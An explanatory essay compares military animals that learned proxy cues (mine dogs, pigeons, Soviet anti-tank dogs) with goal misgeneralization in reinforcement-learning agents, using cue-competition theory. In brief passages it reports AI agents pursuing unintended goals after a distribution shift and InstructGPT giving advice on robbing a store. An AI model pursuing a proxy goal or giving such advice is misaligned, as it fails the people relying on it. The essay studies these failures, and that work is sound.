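# Military Animals That Learned the Wrong Cue, and What They Show About Goal Misgeneralization

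## Targets, proxy cues and misgeneralized goals

Armies train military working dogs for jobs such as finding mines, detecting explosives and attacking enemy soldiers. Trainers cannot explain the job to a dog and can only reward it for doing the right thing in training. Some dogs learn to respond to something that merely accompanied the intended target. Romba's *Tactics in the Development of Mine Detector Dogs*, from around 1970, describes a small test of this on US Army dogs trained with methods that the Army's Land Warfare Laboratory had developed. The testers dug holes along the dogs' route, left them empty and camouflaged them. Eight dogs that had learned to sit beside mines then ran the route. All eight found the holes, and four sat down there as if each hole held a mine.

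Artificial intelligence researchers study a similar fault in programs that learn from reward, and call it goal misgeneralization. The similarity varies from case to case, and describing the cases requires terms from both animal training and machine learning.

### Training by reward

A stimulus is anything an animal can perceive, such as an odour, a sound or a patch of bare soil. A response is what the animal does. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes a response more frequent, such as food for a hungry dog.

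Breland and Bailey (1971) describe the procedure in *Specialized Mine Detector Dog*. They worked for Animal Behavior Enterprises, which had an army contract to train dogs to find the M14, a small plastic antipersonnel mine. The trainer first laid a bare mine on the floor of a room and told the dog to sit next to it, pressing gently on its hindquarters if necessary. When the dog sat, the trainer sounded a clicker and then gave it food and praise. The dog had already learned in obedience lessons that a click meant food, so the click could mark the correct response the moment it happened. Within two or three sessions, the dog sat without command or help.

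The trainers then taught the dog to tell a mine from its surroundings. They put the mine on top of a bucket of washed sand, added a second bucket that held only sand, and changed the positions at random so the dog could not just learn a location. Once the dog chose correctly about three times in four, they began covering the mine with sand, a quarter of an inch at first and eventually five inches. They also increased the number of buckets to as many as six, only one of which held a mine. As the dog improved, it sat waiting while a second handler probed for the mine, and the first handler clicked and fed it only afterward.

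All this work aims at stimulus control. Romba (1974), in *A Study in Training Methodology of Mine Dogs*, gave the usual definition: a response is under stimulus control when the animal makes it in the presence of a set of stimuli and not in their absence. For a detection dog, the response is the alert, usually a sit, by which the dog reports a find. A false alert is an alert where there is nothing to find.

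The definition does not specify which stimuli control the behavior. Burying a mine also loosens the soil, crushes some plants and leaves human scent behind. These traces are called emplacement cues, and in an ordinary training field they are present wherever there is a mine. A dog that sits at each mine and passes ground without mines may therefore be responding to these cues, although its trainer will naturally conclude that it responds to the smell of mines. The mine is the target, the thing the trainers want the dog to find. If loosened soil comes to guide the dog instead, it has become a proxy cue.

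### Why the proxy earns the same reward

Imagine two dogs, one of which has learned to sit at the smell of a mine and the other at loosened soil.

| Place | Dog that follows mine odour | Dog that follows loosened soil |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly buried mine | Sits (correct) | Sits (correct) |
| Undisturbed ground, no mine | Walks on (correct) | Walks on (correct) |
| Refilled empty hole | Walks on (correct) | Sits (false alert) |
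| Old mine under settled soil | Sits (correct) | Walks on (missed mine) |

If the trainers dig only to bury mines, and train the dogs soon afterwards, the soil is disturbed wherever there is a mine and nowhere else. The two dogs then behave identically and earn the same amount of food. More practice on that field will not correct the dog that follows disturbed soil, because it makes no mistakes there.

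In machine learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a training situation as non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Such situations never provide a training signal against the proxy. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner nearly always leads it to the cheese.

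A few exceptions in training may not be enough to separate the target from the proxy cue. Suppose that one training site in a hundred is an empty refilled hole, and that the trainers pass any dog that is right at 98 or more sites in a hundred. A dog that sits at every patch of loosened soil is right at 99 and passes. In a district where nine in ten loosened patches have an innocent cause, the same dog will be wrong at nine in ten of them.

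Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal can diverge, and β the larger share of such situations in use. Scale the total reward to run from 0 to 1, and let ε be how far below the best possible score a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can fall and still pass training. Suppose that in each situation where the two goals can diverge, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than C in reward. Then, if α is no greater than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in use, and falls short of the best achievable score there by more than β times C. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will produce it.

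The policy that training produces depends on the learner. For the mine dogs, Romba pointed out that most mine odours seemed weak compared with the traces of digging. For software, the corresponding factor is inductive bias, the tendency of a program and its training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. The parallel is close enough that Brown and Young (2026) took inspiration from theories of animal conditioning in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a model that predicts which objects a trained program will pursue in unfamiliar settings.

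### Goal misgeneralization

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner met in training and those it meets in use. Most shifts don't separate a target from its proxy. In a new field with a different view, for example, mines are still found under loosened soil. But in an old minefield, rain has settled the ground, so loosened soil no longer shows where the mines are.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards for what it does. Two 2022 papers gave goal misgeneralization its standard definitions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a learned model that behaves as though it were optimizing an unintended goal, although the feedback it received in training was correct. In the paper's fuller definition, the model still has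 the capabilities that the intended goal requires when it is in a new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one.

Behaviour fits a goal, in Shah and colleagues' deliberately minimal sense, if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. The definition can therefore be applied to dogs without settling what a dog wants or what it thinks a mine is. It also doesn't depend on neural networks. One of their examples is a toy flight-booking assistant that looks for a set of preferences to explain a customer's past choices. Several sets explain them equally well, and the assistant happens to choose one in which she likes expensive flights at night.

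*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the fault for reinforcement learning as one in which, after a distribution shift, an agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. The paper's best-known agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. According to the paper, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but stops correlating with it afterwards. It does not always occur when both conditions are met.

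Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, Shah and colleagues' requires that the learner could have carried out the intended task in the new situation, a difference that matters for animals.

Both papers distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which the feedback itself is at fault. Suppose a hurried trainer stops probing for the mine and feeds the dog whenever it sits down confidently. The dog will learn to sit confidently anywhere, and it will get all the food available. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a learner scores well on the reward as given, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on that reward once the situation changes. The dog that sits at empty holes is a case of goal misgeneralization if its trainers still reward it only for finding mines, because sitting at empty holes then earns it nothing.

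A capability failure is a simpler breakdown, in which the learner stops being good at anything relevant. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. Breland and Bailey found that at temperatures above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, their dogs panted heavily, hardly scanned the ground and tended to run over buried mines. The dogs missed the mines because they had more or less stopped searching, not because a rival cue drew them away.

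### Three questions for any case

These distinctions reduce to three questions that a reader can put to any story about a dog or an agent that went wrong.

1. Was the training feedback correct?
2. Did the behaviour stay competent in the new situation?
3. Was it directed at an identifiable alternative to the target?

Feedback is correct when the trainer gives rewards for the target and for nothing else. In a simulation, anyone can check this by reading the code that computes the reward. When a person rewards a dog by hand, a mistake may leave no record. Romba reported that the trainers in his 1974 programme failed mainly by mistiming the food and by cueing the dog before the reward. The same difficulty arises when software learns from human judges. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that its developers trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but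 which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. They leave two explanations open. If the raters had seen few harmful requests, the model may have learned to be informative at all times, a goal consistent with correct feedback. If the raters had preferred such answers, as their instructions to put helpfulness first might have led them to, then the feedback was wrong and the case is misspecification.

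Competence is easier to see, because a dog that sits at an empty hole has searched the ground, found a particular spot and alerted there, which is everything it does at a mine. A stricter test is whether the dog could have done the intended task instead, and that takes more evidence. Four of the eight dogs inspected the empty holes and did not sit, which suggests that at least some dogs could tell an empty hole from one with a mine. Missed mines are harder to interpret. Romba estimated that after several months of weathering, a dog could smell an M14 through at most about half an inch of compacted soil. A dog that walks over a deeper one may be following the wrong cue, or it may have nothing to smell.

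To answer the third question, an investigator has to name the alternative and show that the behaviour follows it when the target is elsewhere. This can take several attempts. The agent that ran past the coin might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to tell which. The alternative must also be consistent with the feedback given in training. A dog that bolts from gunfire flees competently, but if running from noise never earned it food, its flight is not evidence that training taught it the wrong goal.

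### What kinds of record survive

How well we can answer these questions depends on who kept records and why. Trial reports are the most useful military sources because their writers usually recorded how many animals they tested and what they changed. The empty-hole test comes from such a report. It was small, and Romba himself called it simple, but the testers made the comparison that matters by removing the mine and leaving the digging.

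Field reports cover real use but are harder to interpret. The army sent fourteen mine dogs to Vietnam for a six-month evaluation. Romba's partial summary lists 76 responses to ordnance and trip wires, 12 confirmed misses, and 14 alerts that the supported unit never checked, but gives no figure for false alerts. Mines that both the dog and the soldiers passed without noticing could not be counted. Handler debriefings add other details, such as two handlers' accounts of dogs that reacted to Viet Cong fighters waiting in ambush, but these accounts depend on how each handler interpreted his own dog's behavior.

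Controlled experiments offer the best chance of isolating a cue because the experimenter can vary one thing and hold the rest constant. Breland and Bailey randomized the positions of their mines and left some holes empty, but they still warned that success in such a study did not absolutely guarantee that the dogs were using smell.

Memoirs can preserve details that official forms left out, though their writers often knew by then how the story was supposed to end. Retold anecdotes are the weakest material and the most widely read. They tend to include a vivid wrong cue, which answers the third question, but no information about how the trainers gave rewards or what else might have made the animal turn. The most famous story, in which Soviet anti-tank dogs ran to Soviet tanks because they knew the smell of diesel fuel, is poorly documented in this way.

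## How rewarded training teaches the wrong cue

The diesel story is at least psychologically plausible. Animals that earn food in the presence of several cues often learn to respond to only some of them, and not always the ones the experimenter intended. Psychologists call this cue competition, and one of its best-known demonstrations used two pigeons.

### Reynolds's pigeons

In 1961 the psychologist George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a disc lit from behind with different patterns. Vila and Monroy (2015) describe the procedure in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. For three minutes at a time the disc showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking it earned food at unpredictable intervals. For another three minutes it showed a white circle on green, and pecking earned nothing. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the food and showed the four parts separately,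 with each figure on a black background and each colour without a figure. Neither bird pecked much at the circle or the green. One pecked mainly at the triangle, and the other mainly at the red.

Nobody could have seen this difference during training, because the triangle and the red always appeared together. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus. By "attend" he meant only that the aspect controlled the pecking.

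Two birds are a very small sample, and Vila and Monroy list three later replications whose results disagreed with the original. Farthing and Hearst (1970) found pigeons more sensitive to the colour than to the shape. Wilkie and Mason (1976) used a different test, measuring how quickly birds trained on a shape and colour together then learned to work for each part separately. By that measure, both parts had acquired some control over the birds' behaviour. Kendall and Mills (1979) laid the unrewarded shape over the rewarded colour and saw pecking drop, so their birds had learned something about the shape too. An animal that does not respond to a cue in a simple test may still have learned about it.

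Vila and Monroy ran their own version with four psychology students, who had to escape from a collapsing Mayan temple on a computer screen. The exit was at the right angle of a triangle, beside a purple glyph. When the researchers tested the two cues separately, the glyph guided all four students more than the angle did. In a second experiment, they varied the colour of the glyphs, and the angle had more influence than the glyph.

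Experiments since Reynolds suggest when to expect such lopsided results. In *Multiple feature use in pigeons' category discrimination*, Lea, Pothos and colleagues (2018) note that birds are much more likely to use several features when they need all of them to be right every time. When one feature is enough, some birds use only one, but pigeons can still learn to use more. Lea and colleagues trained pigeons on circles that differed in both hue and diameter, and every bird came to use both, although either was enough to solve the task. In another experiment, they adjusted three features of a striped patch until the birds learned about each at roughly the same rate. All three features then influenced the birds' choices, and no single feature dominated consistently across birds. They concluded that it matters how noticeable the features are relative to one another. If Romba was right that most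 mine odours are weak compared with the traces of digging, mine dogs may learn to rely on the digging instead.

### Overshadowing and blocking

Overshadowing occurs when an animal learns less about one cue because a more noticeable cue was always present with it. In a classic experiment, researchers gave quail and rats water that was both dyed and flavoured, then made them ill. According to the summary in *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* (2025), the quail afterwards reacted only to the colour and the rats only to the flavour. Both species had the same water and the same illness, so the difference lay in the animals. The 2025 paper's own experiment trained zebrafish with a light and a magnetic field presented together, and the light completely overshadowed the field.

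Blocking depends on what the animal learned first. *Classical Conditioning* (2018) describes the experiment in which Leon Kamin discovered it. Kamin followed one signal, such as a light, with an electric shock until the animal reacted to the light. He then presented the light together with a sound and followed the pair with a shock. Although the shock always followed the sound, the animal did not react to the sound alone. Rats trained on the pair from the start react to the sound far more strongly. Kamin proposed that learning requires surprise. An animal that already expects a shock when it sees the light is not surprised by the shock, so it does not learn that the sound also predicts it.

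*Ears Wide Shut* (2023) found that none of its more than 1,100 participants had ever noticed that the sound of an arriving lift indicates its direction, although they rode lifts at least once every two weeks on average. The paper suggests blocking as one explanation.

Blocking is also less dependable than psychologists once thought. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, review the dispute, which began when Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce blocking in mice and several strains of rat. Soto replied that existing theories could explain most of the failures, for instance because the tones and lights in some experiments were not equally noticeable to rodents. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, adds that Maes and colleagues used several test trials and relied on a single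 control procedure. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (2016) found blocking robust in mice, but a visual cue blocked another cue only after prolonged training, even if the mice were already responding to it at full strength. Blocking is probably real, but a trainer could not count on it after a few sessions.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that accounts for both overshadowing and blocking. It gives each cue an associative value, V, which stands for how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it meets that cue. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

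ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ΔV is the change in one cue's value on one trial.
- α is the salience of that cue, meaning how readily the animal notices it and learns about it.
- β is the part of the learning rate that depends on the outcome, such as how much the animal wants the food.
- λ is the outcome that actually occurred, usually 1 if the food came and 0 if it did not.
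- ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present on the trial, and so the animal's total expectation.

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Cues compete because they all share this error.

Suppose a dog always meets disturbed soil and explosive odour together, and gets food each time. Let the soil have a salience of 0.4 and the odour 0.1, and let β and λ both be 1. These numbers are invented. On the first trial the dog expects nothing, so the error is 1. Soil gains 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, and odour gains 0.1. On the second trial the dog expects 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Soil gains 0.2 and odour gains 0.05.

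| Rewarded trial | Prediction error | Soil after trial | Odour after trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |
| End point | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Soil gains four times as much associative strength as odour on every trial because it is four times as salient. Learning stops when the total reaches 1, so soil ends at 0.8 and odour at 0.2. If odour had been the only cue, it would have climbed slowly to 1. Soil prevents this, an effect called overshadowing. Once the dog expects the food, mostly because of the soil, no error remains to strengthen odour further.

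The same arithmetic produces blocking. If the dog had first learned the odour alone, up to a value of 1, there would be no prediction error when it later met odour and disturbed soil together, so the soil would gain no value. Breland and Bailey's dogs learned to sit beside a bare mine before anyone buried one. This may have given them some protection against learning the soil cue, although they could see the bare mine as well as smell it.

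We can translate these values into behaviour by assuming that the dog sits whenever its total expectation is above 0.5. After the training in the table, it sits at refilled empty holes, where soil alone contributes 0.8, and walks past old mines, where odour alone contributes only 0.2.

### Adding empty holes

Now suppose the trainers also dig holes, refill them with no mine inside, and give no food there. On these trials λ is 0 and soil is the only cue present. At the first empty hole, soil changes by 0.4 × 1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.32 and falls to 0.48, while odour stays at 0.2. At the next mine the total is 0.68, which leaves an error of 0.32, so soil regains 0.128 and odour rises by 0.032. The table shows what happens when empty holes and mines keep alternating.

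| Rounds of one empty hole, then one mine | Soil | Odour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| End point | 0 | 1 |

Soil falls to 0 and odour rises to 1 because only those values remove the error from both kinds of trial. The error at an empty hole is zero only if soil is worth 0, and the error at a mine is then zero only if odour is worth 1. The trainers have to keep including mines, because training on empty holes alone would bring soil down to 0 but leave odour at 0.2, and the dog would no longer sit anywhere.

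The change is also slow. With the threshold of 0.5, the dog stops sitting at empty holes after three rounds but does not sit for odour alone until after the ninth. In the six rounds between, it would pass a test with empty holes and still miss an old mine. Fewer empty holes slow the change further. Soil takes about 400 trials to fall to 0.03 when only one site in ten is an empty hole, and about 100 when holes and mines alternate.

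### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives the same result for any two animals with the same saliences and training. A researcher can fit a different α to each animal afterwards, but the rule does not predict which animals will differ or how.

Real animals given the same training differ a good deal in how many cues they rely on. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category, and the other four usually did. All six birds reached 90 percent correct, taking between 5 and 36 days. The researchers then removed some circles or put them in conflict, and used a mathematical model to estimate how much each bird relied on each circle. They gave each bird a score from 0, for complete reliance on one circle, to 1, for equal reliance on all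 five. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.87. Even the two fastest birds, which both took five days, scored 0.22 and 0.70.

For part of their early training, two of the slower birds focused on a circle that usually, but not always, indicated the correct choice. They began to peck at the fully reliable circle after their first test sessions, which included patterns with some circles missing. Castro and colleagues think these trials were crucial to the switch, although any choice on them earned food. If so, seeing the cues separately led the birds to switch even without feedback about which cue was correct.

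Some results contradict the rule more directly. The rule predicts no overshadowing on the first trial, because the error is 1 whether a cue appears alone or with others, and the odour in the worked example gains 0.1 either way. Sosa and Treviño cite an experiment by James and Wagner in which rats received a single shock after two cues presented together. The rats later reacted less to either cue alone than to the pair. This may be first-trial overshadowing, or the rats may have reacted less because a single cue seemed different from the pair they had met.

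The rule also fails to explain some experiments in which animals began to respond to the weaker cue after researchers repeatedly presented the stronger one alone with no outcome. Under the rule, what an animal has learned about a cue cannot change while that cue is absent. One explanation, the comparator hypothesis, is that the animals had learned about the weaker cue all along but did not show it while the stronger one was a better signal. If so, a mine dog that ignores mine odour might recover faster than the table suggests. In some cases, a more noticeable cue even improves learning about a weaker one presented with it. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* (2023) cites examples from taste aversion, fear conditioning and spatial learning in animals, and says that theories have had trouble predicting when this will happen.

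A single β does not capture all the ways drives affect learning. The zebrafish paper cites work in which pigeons learned about a light and a sound together. The light dominated when the birds were working for food, and the sound dominated when they were avoiding something unpleasant. The salience of a cue therefore depended on the type of outcome, but the rule keeps α and β separate. The worked example also starts every value at zero, but a dog that is already afraid of gunfire has an association that no food trial created. A single value for expected food cannot show how strongly the noise drives the dog away.

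Context, meaning the surroundings and circumstances of training, can enter the rule as another cue, with its own salience and value. It can also determine which other cue counts. In a second experiment, Reynolds added a side lamp. Pecking the triangle earned food when the lamp was green, and pecking the red earned food when it was yellow. The birds' pecking at red came to depend on the yellow lamp. Simply adding the cues' values does not describe this well, because the lamp changed what red meant to the bird.

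### Theories of attention

Many of these gaps concern α, which the rule treats as fixed. Psychologists were arguing about attention long before 1972, and Sutton and Roberts, in *Attentional Processes in Compound Stimulus Processing by Pigeons*, trace the argument to rats in a T-shaped maze. Food was always in the white box, never in the black one, and the boxes changed sides at random. Many rats began by turning the same way every time. Spence held that such a rat was still learning gradually about every stimulus it sensed when it found food or failed to. Lashley and Krechevsky held that it attended to one thing at a time and learned nothing about black and white until it stopped attending to left and right.

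Rats did learn something about brightness while they were still turning to one side, but they could not take in everything, so neither side of the debate was quite right. In 1971 Sutherland and Mackintosh proposed a compromise in which the brain has an analyser for each dimension, such as brightness or position. Consistent reward strengthens the analyser for the relevant dimension. The strengths of all the analysers add up to a constant, so strengthening one weakens the others, though two may be strong enough to guide behaviour together. If this is right, a dog that learns to rely on the look of the ground will attend less to smell.

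Later theories let α change from trial to trial, and they disagree about what raises it. Mackintosh proposed that a cue gains attention when it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present. He therefore explained blocking differently, arguing that the animal ignores the added cue because it predicts the outcome less well than the old one. Pearce and Hall proposed that attention to a cue rises after a surprising outcome and falls once the outcome is expected. In Esber and Haselgrove's theory, attention depends on the sum of a cue's association with the outcome and its association with the outcome's unexpected absence, so a cue that is only sometimes followed by food can attract a great deal of attention.

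The theories predict different responses to the empty holes. In Mackintosh's theory, soil becomes a worse predictor than odour, so the dog should pay less attention to it and switch cues faster. In Pearce and Hall's theory, attention to soil should at first increase because the missing food is a surprise. In Esber and Haselgrove's theory, soil may stay very noticeable long after the dog begins to sit at it less often. So an observer who sees a dog pause and sniff at an empty hole cannot conclude that the dog takes it for a mine.

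Sosa and Treviño favour Esber and Haselgrove's model, which outperformed its predecessors in a recent simulation study. They also describe experiments by Pearson and colleagues in which people tried to look at a target while a distractor was on the screen. A distractor that only sometimes signalled a reward drew their gaze more than one with steadier rewards, even when the steadier one was worth more on average. This fits the idea that uncertainty attracts attention, although the evidence comes from human eye movements, not animals searching for food.

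Attention also depends on what happened before training. An animal that has often met a cue with no consequence is slower to learn about it later, an effect called latent inhibition. In an experiment by Killcross and Balleine, the effect was strongest when the rats' need during the earlier exposure matched the later reward. Rats that had met a cue while hungry, for example, were especially slow to connect it with food. So a dog that grew up crossing ploughed ground every day on a farm might be slower to learn about disturbed soil than a dog from a kennel, even if the trainers treated both alike.

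### Cues that never come apart

In all of these theories, reward cannot separate two cues that always occur together. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if soil and odour are both present at every rewarded trial, any two values that add up to 1 leave no prediction error. A dog with values of 0.8 for soil and 0.2 for odour will keep them through a thousand more mines, and so will a dog with 0 for soil and 1 for odour.

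Which cue gains more strength therefore depends on the learner. A dog with the saliences reversed, 0.1 for soil and 0.4 for odour, would end with strengths of 0.2 for soil and 0.8 for odour after the same training. Quail relied more on colour and rats more on flavour, and one of Reynolds's two pigeons responded to a triangle while the other responded to a colour. Such differences may also explain why four of Romba's eight dogs sat at the empty holes and four did not. The same ambiguity arises when neural networks learn shortcuts, relying on an incidental feature that fit all their training examples.

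## Soviet anti-tank dogs: training, trials and first use in battle

The Red Army taught dogs to run under tanks by feeding them there. A dog eating under a tank was exposed to the shape of the hull, the noise of the engine, the smell of fuel and grease, and perhaps the quiet of a training ground, and any of these cues could come to control its behaviour. Soviet trial reports from the 1930s describe dogs that kept attacking tanks after bullets had hit them, which does not fit well with the popular story that the trainers used only silent, stationary tanks and the dogs gave up when they met real ones. A report from the autumn of 1941, however, describes dogs that turned round and tried to jump into their own side's trenches.

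### A bomb to drop

In the first version of the task, the dog was meant to carry a bomb to a fixed target, release it by pulling a strap with its teeth, and return safely to its handler before a timer or remote control set off the bomb. According to the usual account, a group of dogs practised this for six months and none mastered it. They did well with a single target, but when the trainers changed the target or its location, the dogs became confused and often came back with the bomb still attached. If the account is accurate, the dogs may have learned a route or a place instead of a kind of target, which would have earned them the same reward as long as nobody moved the target.

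Archival documents record a more successful attempt. Bezuglov (2023), in *Unknown Weapon of the Red Army*, describes trials that began in 1934 at Monino, a military airfield near Moscow, with 18 dogs, including German shepherds, Dobermans and mongrels. A light bomber carried six dogs at a time in boxes and dropped them by parachute from 300 metres, within 400 metres of their targets, which were parked aircraft, a stretch of railway track and a fuel store. Flights and maintenance continued around the dogs throughout. Each box opened on landing, and the dog ran to its target and dropped a six-kilogram saddle there within 35 to 40 seconds. When the load of a German shepherd called Nelly fell off too early, she carried it the rest of the way to the aircraft in her teeth.

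The state commission was impressed by the dogs. Its report of January 1935 listed bridges, fuel stores and aircraft among their possible targets, and said the dogs could also poison reservoirs and carry containers of infectious disease. The army founded a special school near Moscow, recruited 500 cadets for it and bought 1,200 dogs.

The Monino trial contradicts the claim that no dog could learn to deliver a bomb and release it, but it did not test the whole task. A dog dropped behind enemy lines would have no handler nearby to return to, and Bezuglov does not mention any return. He also does not say whether the dogs had already practised with the same aircraft and stretch of track. This matters because the usual account blames the failures on changes of target, so the dogs could have done everything he describes and still become confused at another airfield.

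### Food under the hull

The version used in battle was simpler and killed the dog. Szewczyk (2026), in *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army*, describes the method using German memoirs and Soviet unit records and award applications. Trainers fed the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that a hungry dog would run under an enemy vehicle to look for food. The dog wore pouches of explosive on its flanks and an upright wooden lever on its back. As it crawled under the vehicle, the hull pushed the lever backwards, which pulled out a safety pin and released a striker that hit the detonator. A German army handbook from January 1942 describes the lever as about 20 centimetres long and the charge as weighing 12 kilograms, though other accounts put the charge at four to six.

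In the new task, the dog didn't have to release the charge or return. It only had to go under a tank, as it had always been fed for doing. But the lever would set off the charge under any hull low enough to push it, whichever side owned the vehicle. No dog could learn from success in battle, because its first successful attack killed it.

The dates in Bezuglov's article suggest that the drop-and-return method and the contact charge overlapped somewhat, though histories usually present the contact charge as a replacement for the failed drop-and-return method. The army tested anti-tank dogs in 1931, approved the Monino method at the start of 1935, and sent a platoon of anti-tank dogs against tanks less than three months later.

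### The trials at Kubinka

That platoon had 26 dogs, and the trial took place on 26 March 1935 at the Kubinka tank proving ground near Moscow. Soviet commanders wanted to protect their own vehicles because they believed that Japanese divisions each had a platoon of anti-tank dogs. Engineers brought twelve protective devices for four models of tank. Some of the dogs had learned to attack a tank from below and others to jump on top of it.

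Most of the devices protected the tanks poorly. One tank had a net along its sides and canvas flaps across the front and rear, but every dog released reached it, whether the tank was moving or stationary. Another pushed a revolving shaft fitted with wooden rods, which turned once a second when the tank was moving at five kilometres an hour. Trained dogs got past the rods, even with red ribbons tied to the ends. A swinging net with a siren stopped dogs from jumping onto the tank, but the driver had to keep manoeuvring to prevent them from getting underneath.

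The most elaborate device was a wire screen that carried up to 10,000 volts. Its designers chose a shock too weak to kill, because a dead dog would have left its explosives in the tank's path. They expected the dog to run away, but they had not allowed for speed. The dog and the tank approached each other at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, so the dog was already behind the wire and under the hull by the time it felt the shock.

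The commission also tested the dogs against flamethrowers. Four dogs started 100 metres from two flamethrower tanks moving at 10 to 12 kilometres an hour, and the tanks fired crossing jets of flame at 75 metres. Three of the dogs attacked several times, swerving round the flames. One of them, Vesta, was singed but kept going, got under the jet where it could not reach her, and crawled beneath the tank. Bezuglov adds that some dogs with bullet wounds still reached their targets.

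His summary figure is that in 75 percent of cases the nets and screens could not guarantee to save the tank. This measures how often the devices failed, not how often the dogs hit their targets. He does not say how many runs each dog made or how many dogs refused.

The claim about later trials is stronger but has less supporting detail. Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates a July 1941 report by a military engineer named Gulik and gives its archive reference. Gulik wrote that in trials in 1939 and 1940, a dog with a live charge destroyed an old light tank moving in second gear. The explosion tore off the track, a drive wheel and the turret. In all the other trials, he wrote, the dogs carried dummy pouches and dived under a moving tank "without fail". A factory had already made 3,000 of the pouches.

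Gulik was recommending the weapon a few weeks after the German invasion, and he did not say how many dogs took part or how often they ran. Still, his report and the Kubinka documents agree that before the war some Soviet dogs reliably went under moving tanks. Passing a trial proves little about what the dogs had learned or how other dogs would behave under shellfire.

### The first months at the front

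The army formed its first anti-tank dog battalion on 2 June 1941, with 199 people and 212 dogs. Around the end of July it began to form eight more units. Each was to have four companies of 126 dogs each, for a total of about 4,000 dogs across the eight units at full strength. Szewczyk warns that published accounts of the units' organisation are inconsistent.

According to Russian websites, a mongrel called Irma destroyed the first tank on 27 July 1941. The earliest German account in Szewczyk's article describes an incident from about the same time, but not a battle. Hans von Luck, then a captain in the 7th Panzer Division, recalled in his memoirs that his men came to an abandoned village, where a dog ran up to them wagging its tail and whimpering. When they tried to stroke it, it crawled under an armoured vehicle and exploded. The explosion damaged the vehicle but did not set it on fire.

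Dogs that had to cross open ground under fire fared worse. On 30 September, the personnel carriers of a battle group from the 3rd Panzer Division had stopped by a village church when dogs ran at them from about 40 metres away. The division's veterans recalled that there were seven dogs, that gunfire did not distract them, and that the soldiers shot them all. Paul Carell's popular history from 1964 gives a different account, in which one dog pulled in its tail and was about to turn back until Russian voices shouted at it. Carell also described a successful attack near Karachev two days later. A tank company had just halted in a maize field and switched off its engines when two dogs ran out. One dived under the leading tank and exploded, and the crews shot the other. Carell did not say whether the tank was beyond repair. Szewczyk notes that another historian, using the division's war diary,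 dates the division's first encounter with the dogs to 5 October at the earliest.

By mid-October the Germans were approaching Moscow. Tank Archives' *Tank Dogs in Combat* (2014) includes an order of 14 October sending dog companies to Mozhaisk, Volokolamsk and two other sectors west and north of the city. It notes that much of that ground had already fallen, so the companies probably never fought where they were sent.

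Two days after that order, a Captain Vinogradsky handwrote the most detailed Soviet account of a failure, grouping one unit's dogs by what happened to them.

| What the dogs did | Number in the report |
|---|---|
| Came back soon after release and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches | "Most of the dogs", with six accidents |
| Ran about the field, frightened by artillery and mortars, and hid in craters and gullies | 9 |
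| Died to German gunfire, after which the Germans took them away | 3 |
| Probably exploded near German tanks | 4, with no proof of damage |

Of the nine frightened dogs, explosions killed three, two disappeared, and rifle and machine-gun fire killed the rest as they tried to return to the Soviet position. Nobody tried to recover the three dogs that the Germans took, so the Germans could examine the mechanism. The four probable explosions are the only possible successes in the report, which has no category for dogs that attacked Soviet tanks.

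According to popular accounts, the unit had 30 dogs. That would leave 14 for the first row, making it the largest group but not "most" of the dogs, unless some belong in two rows. The same accounts describe the six accidents as explosions that killed and injured Soviet soldiers. This may be what happened, but the fragment Szewczyk quotes says only that the returning dogs endangered the infantry and that there were six unfortunate accidents.

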